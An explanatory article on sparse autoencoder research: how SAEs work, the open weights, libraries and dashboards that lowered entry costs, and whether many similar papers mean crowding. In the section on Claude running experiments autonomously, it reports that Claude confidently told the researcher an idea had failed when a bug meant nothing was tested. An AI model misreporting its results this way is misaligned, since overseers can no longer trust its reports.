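# Open tools, easy entry and crowding in sparse autoencoder research

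## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does a research project on one involve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, mostly apply SAEs to language models. They hope each learned direction will match one concept a person can recognise, such as French text or flattery, so that a short list of active concepts can replace a long list of unlabelled numbers. From 2024, anyone could download trained SAEs and code for free and browse the SAEs on web pages, and many small, similar papers followed.

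### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 numbers.

Reading such a list one number at a time rarely works, because a neuron seldom responds to only one thing, such as French or dates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

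The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to compress five concepts into two numbers. When the concepts were all present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active concept makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but rare concepts are seldom active at the same time. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have room for far more concepts.

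It is still unclear whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues themselves describe another way such neurons could arise. Their example has a single neuron and four contexts that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. Barez and colleagues add that methods like the SAE can find readable directions without superposition, so finding them does not prove the superposition hypothesis that motivated the search.

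### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

To compute each entry of z, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU step). Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the set of columns is the dictionary. A latent is one of these columns together with its activation on a given input. Many papers call a latent a feature.

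Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but small changes to the weights usually leave the count unchanged, so it has no useful gradient for training. Designers usually also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

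In an invented example, the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and the dictionary has five directions. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, but only the encoder has an offset, which is −0.1 for every latent.

| Latent | Invented label | Direction | Weighted sum | After offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Computer code | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
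| 3 | Legal language | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Dates | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | Recipes | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.68 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the token looks like part of a French contract. The first of the three raw numbers would have been hard to interpret on its own, because it rises with French and code and falls with dates.

The decoder adds 1.9 times direction 1 to 0.9 times direction 3 and gets (1.14, 1.52, 0.9), a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.58. Other codes reconstruct the activation perfectly. One of them, (2.36, 0.48, 0.2, 1, 0), has four active latents and a loss of 0.81. Another, (2, 0, 1, 0, 0), has only two active latents, but its loss of 0.60 is still slightly worse than that of the inexact code, because the penalty pulls every active latent below the value needed for exact reconstruction. Specialists call this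 shrinkage, and several later SAE designs are meant to remove it. If λ is raised to 2, the best available code keeps only the French latent, at 1.0, and the reconstruction loses the legal language. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off at full scale, where a high penalty loses information and a low one leaves too many active latents to interpret.

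The loss does not measure whether latents correspond to concepts. A person labels the latents in the table by examining them after training, so the loss would be the same even if every label were wrong.

### Where the method came from

Sparse coding is older than language models. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to break natural images into simple patterns, and *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied a single dictionary to all the layers of BERT, an early language model. The present line of work began in December 2022 with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. The researchers built artificial activations from directions they had chosen, and found to their "slight surprise" that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those directions. Their results on a small language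 model were inconclusive, and they published early so that others could build on them. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported success on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a one-layer model, splitting 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries.

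Cunningham and colleagues worked at small organisations, including the non-profit EleutherAI and the mentorship programme MATS. So people outside the large laboratories could already carry out a whole SAE project on a small model in 2023, though doing the same on a commercial model was harder.

### The stages of a project

| Stage | What the researcher does | Heaviest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model and layer | Decides where to look | Judgement |
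| Collect activations | Runs the model over a large body of text and saves the activations | Computing, engineering |
| Train the SAE | Fits the encoder and decoder, usually several times | Computing, engineering |
| Check the fit | Measures reconstruction and sparsity | Some judgement, light computing |
| Describe latents | Reads the texts that activate each latent and proposes a label | Judgement |
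| Test an effect or a task | Edits latents, or predicts with them, and compares a baseline | Judgement, some engineering |

Researchers choose a layer partly by guessing where interesting concepts are represented. Templeton and colleagues chose a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They also chose the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, partly because it is smaller than the alternative and so requires less compute.

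Collecting activations doesn't change the model, and the number collected varies widely between projects. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million activations for one experiment, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a model with only one layer. At 512 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, 8 billion activations would fill about eight terabytes of disk. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the latents sharper.

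Most of the specialist skill goes into training. The Conjecture researchers found that larger dictionaries need larger values of λ, so both settings have to be searched together, with a separate training run for each combination. The compute needed for a run grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Some of that compute is wasted, since many latents end up dead, meaning that they never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted about 2% dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4 million entries in the middle one to 34 million in the largest, therefore yielded only about four times as many working latents. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start.

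Checking the fit is quick by comparison. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active latents per token on average, and reconstructions that account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A stricter check is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues preserved 79% of what the layer contributed by this test, and their largest preserved 94.5%. They looked for a single measure of SAE quality but found none that satisfied them, so they used a mixture of measurements and reading latents by hand.

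Researchers can describe a latent slowly and carefully, or very quickly with a language model. Bricken and colleagues took the careful approach to show that a latent they had labelled "Arabic script" was specific to such text, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. In the fast approach, a language model writes a description from sample texts, then uses it to predict where the latent will activate on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored between −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (mainly the number 5).

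Automatic scores of this kind need a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their own model and found the result reassuring, because they could make little sense of the SAE's latents apart from those for single tokens. Both results can be right if reading the latents carefully reveals a difference that the scores don't capture. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that such scores do not necessarily distinguish what a model has learned from structure present before training.

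The last stage tests whether a latent affects the model's behaviour. In the French contract example, a researcher could remove the legal-language latent and see whether the model stops producing legal phrases. Subtracting 0.9 times direction 3 from the original activation gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.1), which removes only the latent's contribution. Feeding in the decoder's output without that latent gives (1.14, 1.52, 0), which also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error, so any change in behaviour might come from that error.

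The next step is to compare the SAE with other methods. Cunningham and colleagues edited activations in Pythia-410M to change which person the model named at the end of a sentence, and needed fewer edits with SAE latents than with principal components, a standard statistical decomposition. For a prediction task such as spotting harmful requests, the usual comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence from such studies. They count a label backed only by selected activating texts as weak evidence, though it is by far the quickest kind to produce. Stronger evidence requires testing a description against difficult counterexamples, or comparing a prediction with a baseline given the same information.

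### What a flood of papers could mean

The barrier to entry in a field is the money, computing, skill and time that a newcomer needs to produce a first publishable result. In SAE research, the computationally heavy steps are collecting activations and training the SAE. A newcomer can skip both by using a shared dictionary, which is a trained SAE whose weights someone has published, and begin by reading latents. Finding and labelling one unusual latent can be enough for a short write-up.

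Many people have started there. The topic page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety work first appears, lists well over a hundred posts. Their subjects include the past tense, calendar terms in one layer of GPT-2, and check in a chess-playing model. Some papers in this literature are incremental, meaning they slightly refine a known SAE method or apply it to one more model or task. These papers are small by design, but they can be correct and useful.

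Do the many small SAE papers show that the research agenda is used up, or only that it is easy to join? There are at least two possible explanations, crowding and saturation. Crowding means that many researchers work on projects so similar that each adds less than it would alone. If thirty people label latents in the same layer of the same model, the thirtieth will add little, though a newcomer with a different question might still learn a great deal. Saturation means that one more project of fixed quality adds little because researchers have already found most of the useful results, so a different question would not help much either. The definition holds quality fixed because easier entry also changes who writes the papers. Crowding and saturation are hard to tell apart from a list of titles, but crowding is a reason for researchers to spread out across different questions, while saturation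 is a reason to leave the agenda.

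## What did shared weights, code and dashboards make cheaper?

In 2023, a researcher who wanted to study an SAE usually had to train one first, which meant collecting billions of activations. By the end of 2024, a researcher could download an SAE that Google DeepMind had trained, load it with a single function call using the SAELens code library, and look up its latents on Neuronpedia, a website where a language model had already described many of them.

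### Trained weights

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist on the MATS mentorship programme, released an early set of shared SAEs with his post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The set had one SAE, with about 25,000 latents, for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. When Bloom replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss stayed below 3.6, compared with about 3.3 normally.

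Computing was already cheap at this scale. A week before the release, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 latents, which he priced at about $10 on a rented GPU. By the time he posted, he could train one with 25,000 latents in three hours. He credited much of the improvement to ghost gradients, a trick for reviving dead latents. Within a day, a reader found a bug in his code for the trick. Bloom later worked out that shrinking the dictionary had also reduced the number of dead latents, which had hidden the bug. Even with two experienced mentors, he had misunderstood why his training runs improved. For GPT-2, then, lack of know-how was a bigger obstacle than lack of money, and people who download his weights need much less know-how.

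Training SAEs on larger models was also expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind released such a set in July 2024 for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer and sublayer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The total is more than 2,000 if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately.

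The team trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. They used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute in total and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. Training a single SAE on them at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second, so the team built servers that could feed several training runs from the same data. Few university groups could have copied this, even with the code.

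A complete set of SAEs also made it easier for outsiders to check whether a latent in one layer reappears in the next, or to trace a computation through the whole model. Most earlier work on modern models had covered only one layer.

Other suites followed. In October 2024 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, which covers every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The company Goodfire released SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter model with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025 and stored about 110 petabytes of data for it. In May 2026 the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models released *Qwen-Scope*, which has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, with one SAE per layer in each group.

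| Suite | Released | Models covered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs | February 2024 | GPT-2 Small | 12 SAEs |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Over 400 SAEs in the main release |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Over 1 trillion trained parameters |
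| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | 544 SAEs |

The later suites also contain more kinds of material. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders, which imitate what a sublayer computes instead of reconstructing an activation, and SAEs for the chat versions of the models. For some settings, it includes several versions of the same SAE trained from different random starts. A newcomer can therefore check whether an interesting latent reappears in a second training run without having to do that run themselves.

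Testing released SAEs can take far less data than training new ones. For one of its tests, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) compares 44 released SAEs from four suites, using at most 150,000 activations for each. Training even the smallest SAEs in Gemma Scope took 4 billion tokens, more than 25,000 times as many.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, still described training as expensive and the available open SAEs as limited, and trained another suite on 14 GPUs. It covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, whereas Qwen-Scope mostly covers the base versions. Most of these researchers work at Alibaba, which also produced Qwen-Scope, and they describe Qwen-Scope as concurrent work. The two suites differ enough for both to be useful, but they show that even people who build shared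 dictionaries can end up working on closely related projects.

### SAELens

Each suite of downloadable weights has its own conventions. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, for instance, the user has to centre and rescale each activation and subtract the decoder's offset before encoding it, while Gemma Scope's weights work on the activations directly. A user who skipped those steps with OpenAI's SAEs would get the wrong latents and no error message.

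SAELens is a free library that loads SAEs from several sources into a common format. In the main example in its documentation, the user passes the names of a Gemma Scope release and one of its SAEs to `from_pretrained`, which downloads that SAE. The SAE has about 16,000 latents and is for layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model. A second function, `encode`, turns activations into latents, the step done by hand in the French contract example in the previous section. The user still has to run the language model to get activations, but only on the texts of interest.

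Bloom began the library, and Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin are also listed as authors. According to piwheels' *sae-lens* page, version 0.1.0 appeared on 6 April 2024 and version 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025, with well over a hundred versions in between.

The main purpose of SAELens changed over time. In the description of an early version, *SAE Lens*, Bloom expected the library to be valuable mainly because it would let people train SAEs "with relatively little expertise". He suggested settings for GPT-2 and said he could run the code on his MacBook, though he mostly used a GPU. By version 6, the developers expected most users to load SAEs rather than train them, so their migration guide lists the changes to loading first. They also removed many old training options because the long list had confused and intimidated new users. Two of these options concerned ghost gradients and the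 starting value of the decoder's offset, which Bloom had counted among his most important improvements 17 months earlier. Training advice changed so quickly that a newcomer working alone in 2024 could easily have spent weeks learning methods that specialists were about to drop.

The library's tutorials are notebooks, which combine explanation with code that runs in a web browser. They cover loading an SAE, working out which words a latent makes more likely, and training a new SAE. A student can copy one, change the text or the latent, and get a result the same day. Each copied example also includes a particular model, layer and dictionary, so many beginners will study the same 16,000 latents unless they change those too.

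### Neuronpedia

After training, describing the latents used to be the slow part of a project. To inspect a latent, a researcher has to run the model over a large amount of text, then find, store and display the passages where the latent is most active. Repeating this for the roughly 300,000 latents in Bloom's 12 SAEs takes database work as well as scientific work.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had built Neuronpedia in 2023. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recounts that the site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He then made a game in which the public tried to explain the neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored better than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 Lin closed it and, with Bloom's guidance, turned the site over to interpretability researchers. The two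 thought engineering difficulties could slow or stop SAE research, and they expected the problem to get worse as people trained more SAEs on larger models. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, paid for the first year.

Each latent on Neuronpedia has a dashboard page that shows the texts that most activate the latent, the words it makes more or less likely, how often it is active and usually a proposed description. A visitor can type in a new sentence to see whether the latent activates, or amplify the latent and watch the model's output change. Someone with no programming experience can do all of this in a few minutes.

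Cheaper automatic labels made dashboards on this scale affordable. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. When Lin made the site's code and data public in March 2025, it held more than 50 million explanations. Those would have cost about $43,000 at EleutherAI's lowest rate and nearly $7 million at the earlier rate. The actual cost depends on which models wrote the explanations, but no volunteer project could have paid the higher sum.

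In March 2025, Lin counted 11 models, more than 60 million latents and over four terabytes of data on Neuronpedia. By October 2026, the site listed about 40 models and model variants and more than five terabytes of data, and its funders included Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Many of its newest featured projects use methods other than SAEs, such as tracing circuits or translating activations into sentences, so not all of its growth is in SAE research.

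The number of people who use these tools is much less clear. Neuronpedia advertises the size of its collection but not its number of visitors. The download page for Bloom's weights, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, has no download count because the hosting site does not track that model. On the software site GitHub, the page of Decode Research, which maintains SAELens, showed about 1,000 stars and 196 forks in November 2025. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code, and someone who only runs the library in a notebook needs neither. The counts are respectable for a specialist library, but they don't show how many researchers use it or how many papers it has contributed to.

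Dashboards also reduced the effort needed for some kinds of evidence far more than for others. Labels based on selected texts, which Lamsiyah and colleagues rank as weak evidence, now take almost no effort to produce. Bloom warned in 2024 that the most activating examples "can be very misleading" and suggested that beginners look for dashboards that had misled people. Neuronpedia lets visitors test a label by typing in new sentences, but this helps only if they think of a sentence that might prove the label wrong.

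### How large was the saving?

Gemma Scope's compute would take a single A100, a common data-centre GPU, an estimated 140,000 hours, or about 16 years. This assumes Gemma Scope used 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, which OpenAI reported as about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. That share is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. An A100 might sustain 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, so the work would take about 500 million seconds.

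A second figure from the company supports the first. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, and training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Fifteen percent of that is about 6.5 × 10²² operations.

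If renting an A100 costs $2 an hour, the computing for Gemma Scope would cost about $280,000, before storage and salaries. Renting the same GPU for five hours to study one of the finished SAEs would cost $10. Rental prices vary, and Bloom's figures from 2024 work out at 50 cents an hour for a smaller card. Whatever the price, Gemma Scope takes about 28,000 times as many GPU hours as the study.

That comparison exaggerates what most newcomers saved, because hardly any of them would have trained 400 SAEs. A fairer comparison is with training one SAE with 131,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It has about 0.94 billion parameters, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes 6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. To collect the activations, the researcher must also run the first half of the language model, which has about 4.5 billion parameters, over the same tokens.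 At about two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 4.5 billion × 8 billion, or 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all of Gemma Scope | 6.3 × 10²² | 140,000 | $280,000 |
| Collect activations and train one large SAE | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 260 | $520 |
| Study a finished SAE for an afternoon | Very few | 5 | $10 |

Lieberum and colleagues' timings are consistent with the middle row. Each batch of 4,096 tokens took them 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Trying five sparsity settings on the same stored activations would raise the cost from $520 to about $1,300. A beginner's code would probably also run less efficiently than Google's.

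Someone studying one layer of a mid-sized model therefore saved perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. A student without a grant might not have had that money, but it is far less than a laboratory's budget. The time saved was probably worth more, because the student no longer had to learn to store 100 tebibytes of activations or to recognise a badly trained SAE. Only projects that needed many layers at once saved hundreds of thousands of dollars.

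### What stayed expensive

Finding a question is still hard. Lieberum and colleagues, who released the weights, tried to help by ending their 2024 paper with 25 open problems, from whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model to how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers. A beginner can pick a question from a public list like this, but so can every other beginner. The list also goes out of date. It had a section on improving SAEs, but the list in *Gemma Scope 2* doesn't, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are now "less excited" about basic research into new SAE architectures. They ask for more work on practical uses, including tasks where researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines.

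Loading an SAE takes a minute, but comparing it fairly with a baseline requires labelled examples, a competing method and equal effort on both methods. Suppose a researcher wants to detect harmful requests and looks for the best of 16,000 latents, using 100 test examples of which half are harmful. A useless latent that is active at random on half of all inputs would agree with 70 or more of the 100 labels only about four times in 100,000. With 16,000 such latents, there is nearly an even chance that at least one would. The researcher therefore has to choose the latent on one set of examples and test it on another, then compare it with a linear probe trained and tested on the same two sets. Collecting two clean sets of labelled examples can take weeks.

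Tests of whether a latent affects behaviour have become easy to start, but they are still hard to do well. A researcher can steer a model with one line of code that adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. The *Qwen-Scope* team had a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They found a highly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. Anyone with the weights could produce a similarly clear demonstration in an afternoon. It takes much longer to establish whether the same edit works on a thousand other prompts, damages the model's legitimate use of Chinese, or does better than an edit that uses a direction found without an SAE.

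He et al. steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, using three datasets. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick to compute and common in the field, but a model can apologise and then comply. People or a second model would have to read the answers to catch that, and shared weights and dashboards don't reduce that work.

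Each new model usually brings new expense because it needs its own dictionaries, although Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs from a base version of Gemma 2 worked nearly as well on its chat version by one measure. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 but its SAEs only in December, so for nine months anyone who wanted a full suite for that model would have had to train it. With 14 GPUs, He and colleagues covered every layer of two smaller Qwen3 models but only the first nine of the 36 layers in the 8-billion-parameter one. Individuals can fill some of the gaps. Chanin, for example, has put SAEs for several recent Gemma and Qwen models on Neuronpedia. Outsiders cannot train SAEs for closed models such as Claude because they have no access to the activations.

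### When Claude ran the experiments

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin automated much of the remaining work of designing an SAE. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and ran the model in a loop. In each round, Claude proposed a change to the SAE's design, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas from the file.

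The target was SynthSAEBench, a benchmark Chanin and his colleagues had built from artificial activations. They had chosen the 16,000 underlying concepts themselves, so they could check an SAE's latents against the right answers, which is impossible with a real language model. Training one SAE on it takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The main score, F1, combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's appearances it detects, and a perfect latent scores 1. The best existing design scored 0.88, and a linear probe trained with the correct labels scored 0.97.

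Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day. A second score, for how closely the learned directions match the true ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin lists five changes behind the improvement. One was his own idea. Claude found two among the options in his existing code, one of them with a hint from him, and two in published papers without prompting.

The change that impressed Chanin most came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that he had never heard of. An ordinary SAE encodes an activation once. Claude's version then computes the reconstruction error and uses it to correct the latent values. In the French contract example, the first pass gave the two active latents values of 1.9 and 0.9 and left an error of (0.06, 0.08, 0.1). Applying the encoder's directions to that error gives 0.1 for each of the two latents. Claude's method adds 0.3 times this result, which raises the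 values to 1.93 and 0.93 and reduces the squared error from 0.02 to about 0.01. In follow-up tests, Chanin found that more than three rounds of correction made the latents worse, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

Claude also made mistakes. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, and Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It also tended to keep building on the first thing that worked. Chanin compared it to "a really fast and extremely smart masters student" who needs some guidance.

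Chanin has not shown that the gains carry over to real language models. The setting that worked best on the artificial data seemed to make the correction step break SAEs trained on a language model, and with weaker settings he could not tell improvement from chance. Because the standard tests for these SAEs are noisy, he would have to train many copies of each design, and he estimated that testing one change properly would cost over $1,000. That is close to the $1,300 estimated above for five training runs on Gemma 2 9B, and he considers it too expensive for an independent researcher who isn't already fairly sure of the result.

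A commenter who had worked on automated research with probes raised a more general objection. An AI system can try far more ideas than a person, and if it keeps whichever scores best on the same test, some of its apparent progress will be luck. The same problem arose with the 16,000 latents, but here the system is choosing among designs. The commenter's team had seen this happen, and reported its main results on data that the system had never used. Chanin agreed that there was probably a lot of this in his experiment too, but argued that the method would be worthwhile even if 90% of its findings were noise, provided the rest contained a real insight.

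The rise from 0.88 to 0.97, enough to match the probe, is unlikely to be pure luck. Chanin's other suspicion, that Claude had fitted the design too closely to one artificial dataset, is more plausible. He planned to build several more datasets with different properties to test this.

Another reader replied that he had set Claude agents to work on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. The agents had found a different method that scored 0.989, but it hadn't been tested on real models either. Two people had independently automated the same project in the same month at little cost, and neither yet knew whether the result was useful.

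## How did courses and mentorship programmes lead newcomers to similar projects?

Lectures and exercises on SAEs appeared within eight weeks of Anthropic's first paper on them, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out on 5 October 2023. On 23 October Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors many newcomers to interpretability, posted an open replication. On 20 November he began a month of online training for MATS candidates, with lectures on SAEs. Nine days later Callum McDougall published free SAE exercises that anyone could run in a browser. These dates come from *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* and programme reports.

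### From a first exercise to a first paper

McDougall wrote *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), a set of exercises, for ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a full-time course he founded. He released them more widely after talking to Nanda and others in MATS's interpretability groups. In one exercise, students rebuild the tiny network that stores five concepts as a pentagon, then train an SAE that recovers all five.

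He published a much larger version in October 2024, after SAELens, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope had all become available. Its longest part starts with loading released SAEs through SAELens and looking up their latents on Neuronpedia. Students then rebuild a dashboard piece by piece and look for the latents GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They train an SAE near the end.

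ARENA's third run, in early 2024, had 11 participants. The fourth, that September, had 33, chosen from about 350 applicants. They spent one week on interpretability, with SAEs as one of about nine topics, and a final week on a project of their own. Later runs were slightly smaller, with 27 people in autumn 2025 and 29 at the start of 2026. The eighth run, in May and June 2026, had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. The interpretability week still covered SAEs, alongside newer methods such as attribution graphs, which map how active latents influence one another. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 2025 course in Sydney and Melbourne, where 21 people worked through ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays for 14 weeks.

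People who can't get a place on a course can follow Nanda's free guide for newcomers, which he last revised in September 2025. He allows at most a month for the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then longer projects in sprints of a week or two. He lists four essential techniques: using SAEs, linear probes, reading the texts that most activate part of a model, and activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter). He adds that readers only need to write code that uses an SAE, not code that trains one.

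The next step is usually a mentorship programme, where a newcomer does research under someone experienced. ARENA says its alumni go on to programmes including MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal. At LASR Labs, in London, small teams spend about three months writing a paper. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, lasts about as long but is part-time and mostly remote. Some programmes admit far more people. EleutherAI accepted 142 of more than 500 applicants to its Summer of Open AI Research and divided them among 12 projects, some on interpretability. At the end, 99 participants were still active.

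MATS has published the fullest figures on what its participants study, though they cover interpretability as a whole and not SAEs alone.

| Programme | Dates | Length | People | Share on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's training phase for MATS | November–December 2023 | About 5 weeks | 30 | All |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | January–March 2024 | 10 weeks | 63 | 44% of research |
| MATS, summer 2024 | Summer 2024 | 10 weeks | About 90 | 35% planned |
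| ARENA, fourth run | September–October 2024 | 5 weeks | 33 | One week of teaching |
| MATS, winter 2025 | January–March 2025 | 10 weeks | About 80 | Deliberately reduced |
| ARENA, eighth run | May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 26 | One week of teaching |

In summer 2023, a fifth of final projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 44% of research and 52% of final talks were on interpretability. The categories may not match exactly, but a rise that large is probably real. It came just as the first big SAE results appeared.

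In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues point out that their programme had about 60 scholars in a field of about 500 technical researchers, so backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the whole field. They therefore planned to reduce interpretability's share of scholars to 35% for the summer. But MATS also grew to about 90 scholars that summer, so the planned share came to about 32 people, compared with 28 the previous winter. Unless the final share was well below the plan, the number of newcomers doing interpretability increased.

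In the discussion of the winter report, one reader argued that scholars' interests came from the programme and its selection process. A MATS staff member said that interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and prospective mentors. Both claims can be true, because many applicants had already learned interpretability from the same few courses and guides, so the training system had influenced their preferences too.

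### Why short programmes produce similar projects

Nanda's training phase in late 2023 was also a selection round. For three weeks the 30 candidates attended lectures, read papers including *Towards Monosemanticity*, and programmed in pairs. Each pair then had two weeks for a research sprint. Nanda chose 10 people for the main programme, mostly based on the sprint, so candidates had reason to choose a method he had just taught. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so a topic picked in a hurry could occupy someone for months. Nanda still selects people this way. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates.

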